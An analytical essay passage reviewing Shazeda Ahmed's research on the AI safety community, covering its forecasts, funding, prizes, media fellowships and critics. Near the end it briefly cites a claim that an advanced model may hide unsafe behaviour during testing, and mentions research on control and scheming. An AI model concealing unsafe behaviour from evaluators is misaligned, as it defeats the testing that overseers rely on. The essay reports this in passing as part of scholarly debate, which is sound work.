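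This test works badly for the questions that matter most to the community. A forecaster can collect hundreds of scores on elections and product launches, but no one would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. A good record on short-term questions is still some evidence of judgement, though it is weaker evidence when the subject is less like anything that has happened before.

Forecasts affect the other sites whether or not anyone can check them. If the student believes that AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, will arrive in five years, she has a reason to change jobs now and work on methods that could be ready in time. Ahmed adds that organisations linked to the community poll the public on whether AI will kill everyone, then give the percentages to the media and policymakers. These polls measure what people fear, but readers can easily mistake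 them for forecasts when they see the results in a headline.

### Research papers

The people who write AI safety papers work at technology companies, non-profits and universities. Ahmed and her colleagues found that most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. Many had read the same books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's writing on effective altruism.

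Much of the AI safety community's work produces technical fixes for existing models. Ahmed's example is watermarking, which marks a chatbot's text so that software can recognise it later. She thinks such work is valuable but doubts that it needs to be presented as saving humanity. The First Monday paper concluded that the community's proposals had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeats this judgement.

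People discuss the papers on the forums, and forecasters use them as evidence of how fast AI is improving. The papers also determine what applicants need to know. A student who has read the alignment literature can discuss its open problems with an employer, while one who spent those years studying labour law may find fewer job openings.

### Prize competitions

Prizes bring in people who don't work in the field. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, offered $100,000 in prizes for imagined futures with advanced AI. Students could enter a contest to write clear summaries of AI safety research. Another competition offered $20,000 for short, effective arguments that AI safety matters.

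The organisers of a contest decide what counts as a good entry, and a prize for persuasive arguments that AI safety matters rewards entrants for defending a conclusion the organisers already hold. The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize was better designed because it offered money for arguments that would change the fund's views, in either direction, about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

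That contest also connected all four sites. The fund announced it on the forum, asked entrants to respond to its forecasts with their own research, and intended to use what it learned to help decide which work to support. FTX collapsed within two months of the announcement.

### Influence outside the community

The authors write that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to the community for solutions, and that its members will continue to have a voice because they have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. Some examples came up in the conversation with Hendrix. At a forum hosted by the American senator Chuck Schumer, participants were asked for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, said effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

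Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes the study's sentence about the community's spread and agrees that the community can shape public debate. But he points out that a widely publicised letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had not slowed it.

The study also reviews published criticism. Many critics work in AI ethics, which concentrates on documented harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition. Ahmed often cites the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argued in 2015 that effective altruism makes people feel they are contributing to radical change while they maintain the status quo. She also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes the movement's palatable public causes, such as animal welfare, from a more contestable core that includes AI risk.

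The authors find that the community's influence persisted despite the criticism. This could be because the community had money and good connections, or because the critics failed to answer its main arguments. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is another likely cause. Ahmed told Overthink that the chatbot's performance made many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly very concerned. Field-building prepared people to explain the danger to journalists and officials, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many of them asked about it that year.

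### What the design can establish

Ahmed and her co-authors aimed for "a rich analytical description" of the AI safety community and chose not to examine parallel groups in depth. They explain persuasively how the community's parts fit together, but they cannot show how unusual those parts are, because many fields have prizes, job boards, favourite books and a few dominant funders. Knorr Cetina could say what was distinctive about particle physics because she compared it with molecular biology. A similar comparison with AI ethics or climate science would show whether AI safety is more closed than those fields or has only built its institutions faster.

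The authors also describe the overlapping groups as "one coherent" community, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. The interviewer asked people to give their own views rather than defer to others, which suggests deference was a known problem.

The study's materials date mostly from 2022 and 2023. The team posted an early version, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, in November 2023, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) still cites it. The field's funding has since changed considerably. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes joined what had been "a one-donor field". It also reports that investors put about $268 million into safety startups. A repeat of the study would have to start with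 government and venture capital funding as well as a billionaire's foundation.

First Monday published the study in a special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). In *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. They told Hendrix that many of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that contributors reviewed one another's work in a deliberately "supportive" process. This process may have allowed the publication of good research that timid reviewers would have rejected, but it also means that a study of a like-minded community was reviewed by people who largely shared its authors' concerns.

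Neither these limits nor the study's findings are evidence for or against the community's views on AI. The student came to her beliefs through friends, a book and a job, but beliefs learned from others can be true. Most people who believe in atoms learned about them from teachers and textbooks. An account of how a belief spreads helps in deciding how much weight to give to the number of people who hold it. If a thousand researchers independently concluded that AI could cause human extinction, their agreement would be strong evidence. If they all read the same three books and then worked for funders who had read them too, their agreement would add much less to the books' arguments, though the arguments themselves would be no better or worse.

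Ahmed and her coauthors say that understanding the community's culture is "crucial to evaluating" its claims. This is reasonable for a senator who cannot follow the technical papers and has to decide whom to trust, but too strong for a researcher, who can check an experiment without knowing who paid for it. In interviews Ahmed goes further and calls the community's fears speculative, but to support this conclusion she would need evidence about AI systems, which a study of forums and prizes does not provide.

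The concept of an epistemic community can also support the opposite attitude. A talk described in ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* uses it to work out when policymakers should defer to experts on AI. The speaker argues that the stakes are high enough for policymakers to assume that researchers who fear superintelligence are broadly correct.

### The alignment interviews

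Ahmed and the same colleagues also interviewed people who work on alignment. She told Overthink that they asked interviewees what they do every day and how they know they are getting closer to a solution. Princeton CITP announced the interviews and the First Monday paper as two projects in progress. Ahmed was due to share preliminary findings at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

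The interview study does not seem to have been published. Its only results on record are remarks such as Ahmed's comment that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest". The interviews might show whether people accept the community's ideas all together or choose among them, a question the first study leaves open.

A survey offers a partial substitute. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers did not think their field was on track to solve the problem. They generally rejected the idea that safety work and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, but wrongly predicted that their colleagues would accept it.

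In a 2026 paper on a related subject, Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on "value alignment" from 2016 to 2024 and did no interviews. In a typical value alignment method, a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers from a chatbot, and developers then train the chatbot to give more answers like it. Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the papers never said what they meant by "values", 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

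The missing definitions are a fair criticism of papers that promise to align AI with human values. The dominance of preferences is less surprising, because the sample came from papers citing four influential works on training models with human feedback, which relies on preferences. The authors report that annotators agreed around 85 per cent of the time on average, but the figures they list for their 15 questions average about 70 per cent. Agreement was 86 per cent on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 51 per cent on whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

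## Ahmed's criticisms of AI safety and the replies to them

Ahmed made her harshest judgements of the AI safety community in interviews, not in the First Monday paper. Most are from 2024, on Overthink and in the podcast with Hendrix, with a few in her more recent conversation with UCLA DataX. She doesn't dismiss the whole field. On Overthink she agreed with a friend who thought things could "get really weird really soon" and did not want to discard everything the community works on. She also said that treating AI ethics as the opposite of AI safety had never made sense to her.

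### A closed community

Ahmed told Overthink that AI safety is less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests. She said its members have "very limited ways of knowing" and draw selectively from philosophy and geopolitics.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far safety researchers keep to themselves. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 per cent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. (The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' shares.)

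Ethics researchers are therefore almost as inward-looking as safety researchers. The headline number also makes the gap between the fields look wider than it is, since half of the researchers in the network had published work that used both fields' terms. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. But they left out preprints and forum posts, which are central to the community Ahmed studied.

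*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found a much broader field. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, the category that included existential risk. The review is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI safety is only about extinction, but a weaker reply to Ahmed, because many of the papers probably came from outside the community she studied. The search looked for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" and excluded LessWrong.

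Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* supports Ahmed more strongly. It describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and sometimes homes. They have a reason to avoid the usual academic channels, because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and the technology changes in that time. One drawback is duplicated work. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work inside, "reinvent" existing methods.

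Several of Transformer's readers objected. One called the criticism "a few years out of date" because training groups now advertise on LinkedIn to people outside effective altruism, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another pointed to £15 million in British government grants for outside researchers, and said that most people who go through MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, publish at a main conference. Others agreed with the essay, including someone who runs an AI safety programme and thinks the community spends too little time checking its assumptions. Training groups do recruit outsiders, but newcomers who take the same courses and apply to the same funders may end up thinking alike.

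*Whose Safety?* provides the most direct evidence about "ways of knowing". It used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. About 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only 1 per cent included studies of people, compared with 10.5 per cent of ethics papers. Testing the model is a sensible way to find out whether it will follow a dangerous instruction, but it is little help in finding out whether people come to depend on the model or believe its mistakes. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that AI safety does not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. But the experts thought the two fields were divided by a lack of access to each other's people and knowledge, rather than by disagreement about what matters.

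### Money and attention

By 2024 Ahmed thought AI safety was no longer neglected, and asked what the community would do with its power. She later told UCLA DataX that the belief that AGI will solve all social problems receives "far more funding" than work on the everyday harms of AI. Her comparison seems to combine money for building AGI with money for making it safe.

Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for AI ethics, so the imbalance Ahmed describes is likely but unmeasured. Whether safety is still neglected also depends on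 what its funding is compared with. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is more than 60 times the $205 million from Coefficient Giving.

Roytburg and Miller use the name "Distraction Argument" for the wider complaint that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and time from people whom AI is already harming. The argument holds only if more resources for safety mean fewer for ethics, and research output gives only limited support for that. *Whose Safety?* found that safety grew from 0.5 per cent of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics. Over the same years the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. But at the mainstream machine learning and language conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent.

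The argument works better for politicians, whose time is limited. Ahmed told Hendrix in May 2024 that giving in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety takes time policymakers could spend on problems with testable solutions. Her example was bioweapons. She said that instructions have been online since the internet began and that the hard part is the physical work, so a law might prevent something that would never have happened.

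But a law that prevents a disaster looks the same afterwards as a law nobody needed. Few people would call a sea wall a waste just because there hasn't been a flood. Policymakers need to know how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be, and whether AI gives attackers practical help that written instructions don't. Researchers can test the last question without waiting for an attack.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for work that would serve both AI ethics and AI safety. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and safety papers on anticipating risks from new capabilities, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", which means working together on shared problems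 while being open about disagreements. They prefer this to attacking the other side, ignoring it, or sharing conferences without really talking.

A law that let outsiders inspect a model, for example, would help both a researcher looking for racial bias and one looking for deception. A foundation with a fixed budget would still have to choose between the two kinds of research when funding other projects.

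### Journalists paid by philanthropy

Ahmed told UCLA DataX that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already hold AI safety ideas when they arrive. She worries that they are "laundering that ideology through major media". She also said that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field, and that a newcomer might think their views are the consensus.

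Klaudia Jaźwińska, a co-author of the First Monday paper who has written about AI and journalism for the Columbia Journalism Review, increasingly believes that this distorts the picture. Ahmed says Jaźwińska bases this belief on their recent research, which does not seem to have been published, so it is unclear whom they counted. A list of influential people is also not a survey of expert opinion, and Ahmed's own work describes the community as very influential, which makes giving it a fifth of the places easier to defend.

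The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs the best-known fellowship and says it has supported more than 50 journalists. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a dispute over one of them. NBC News had reported that OpenAI made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. Tarbell was paying the reporter, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. After OpenAI complained, NBC quietly added a disclosure.

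Tarbell's director answered that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write. Coefficient Giving, another of its funders, said it has "no involvement in coverage decisions". People at the newsrooms confirmed to Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. He found that the fellows had produced scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still advised editors to think twice. Transformer, which Tarbell launched and which has Coefficient Giving as its main funder, published the essay on the community's insularity, and this is evidence for the funders' side.

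A firewall stops a funder from changing a story, but the funder can still influence who writes it. In its pitch to donors, the Tarbell Center warns that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism or loss of control, and it sets a target of 10,000 stories by 2030. An organisation with these views can affect which subjects newspapers cover by choosing which journalists to train. But philanthropy also pays for reporting closer to Ahmed's concerns. The Pulitzer Center has supported 27 journalists since 2022 through its AI accountability fellowships.

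"Laundering" suggests hiding the source of the money, which fits the NBC story before the disclosure but not the fellowships in general. Ahmed's practical proposal, as she described it to Hendrix, is more modest: AI safety needs the kind of funding disclosures expected of tobacco-funded research. She also told him that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people leave out a project's connection to effective altruism. Disclosure will matter more as safety groups start paying online creators. The safety group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

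### Hype and progress

On Overthink, Ahmed called the public release of ChatGPT "a marketing stunt". She added that the mathematician John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. She cited the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who warns against assuming that a system does what its makers advertise. By this reasoning, people who want to stop AI because it is too powerful are advertising it too. After the recording, Ahmed told the hosts that above all she wanted listeners to leave with a sense of calm.

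Some later research supports her view that the fears are speculative. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined the assumptions behind existential risk from AI. According to a summary from Human-IST, a research institute in Fribourg, the 81 peer-reviewed papers they read contained "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

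The charge of hype has held up much worse. Even *Whose Safety?*, which is sharply critical of AI safety, relied on a language model to read the titles and abstracts of almost 70,000 papers. When a second model repeated the first round of sorting on a sample, the two agreed in 98 per cent of cases. One of the community's oldest fears is that AI will help to build better AI, and the leading labs already use AI for a growing share of their research. There is now some practical evidence for that fear, though it does not show that AI will escape human control. Ahmed's suspicion of company optimism is better supported. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for talk of the downsides.

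In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when that time was up, and whether they would have "some new excuse". Those deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029, so it is too early to call the forecasts wrong.

Ahmed also complained that AI safety has few "specific wins" or measurable signs of progress. Engineers can show that a plane is safe because they know what it is for and where it will fly, while a chatbot has no such limits. Keivan Navaie agrees in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, and adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing.

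Progress on narrower problems is easier to measure. In the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed in 2025, the most common kind of work was building and testing algorithms, such as classifiers that withstand noisy data or deliberate attacks. These are specific successes, but they provide little evidence about whether a much more capable system would stay under control. Researchers can also misread their own results. According to a paper quoted by Transformer, people who are worried about AI may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour, and so repeat the mistakes of ape language research 50 years ago. Ahmed's complaint is therefore strongest when applied to the dangers that most worry the community.

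Ahmed told UCLA DataX that policymakers should listen to experts on the social side of AI at least as much as to technical experts. That advice does not depend on whether AI is overhyped, and it matters more if the technology is powerful.

### The charge of eugenics

Ahmed also told Overthink that AI safety should answer the charge, made by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, that AGI is a eugenicist project. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres told Hendrix that these ideas inspired the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their goal is to replace humanity with a "radically enhanced" species. *Whose Safety?* summarises the link to eugenics as a shared conception of IQ and intelligence.

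Ahmed herself added that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes thought experiments about selecting embryos for particular traits, and that the building of the AI safety field reminds her of race science, whose supporters created journals to make it look legitimate. The comparison to race science is weak because every new field creates places to publish. AI ethics, for example, started its two main conferences in 2018.

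The history of an idea cannot show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in hiring. A powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous no matter who first described it, and the argument for worrying about it does not depend on ranking people by intelligence.

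Studying history can still help identify assumptions that need checking, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that a machine with enough of it would surpass people at everything. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, a machine might be brilliant at mathematics but poor at persuading people, and forecasts that rely on one scale would go wrong.

The history matters more for questions of value. According to Torres, many people in these movements would consider it an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never became posthuman. Someone who donates to reduce existential risk may think they are only helping to prevent extinction, so they have good reason to ask what future the recipient wants. The answer will vary, since many people at the AI companies reject this vision or don't know about it, according to Torres, who spent ten years in the movement.

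### Later work on the same questions

Wang (2024) made early use of the First Monday paper in *Contesting AI Safety*, which compares two American documents. A California bill, SB 1047, treated safety mainly as preventing mass casualties, while the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included protection from discrimination, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang argues that the vague word "safety" lets groups with different aims work together without agreeing on what it means.

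Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes eight principles to make research stricter, including registering hypotheses in advance, disclosing funding, and commissioning at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and only Navaie coded the papers. Navaie takes the catastrophic risks seriously and therefore wants much stronger evidence that a system is safe, whereas Ahmed calls the same risks speculative and wants policymakers to spend less time on them.

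*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, extends the critique to race. Of the 2,182 safety papers it covers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because they classify most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and found only three that described racial harm as a matter of safety.

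Silva and Oduro were surprised to find only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk, the subjects closest to the community's public warnings. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe dominates safety research. The count is probably too low, because many researchers study interpretability and alignment training with the same dangers in mind. It also leaves out company reports and web forums.
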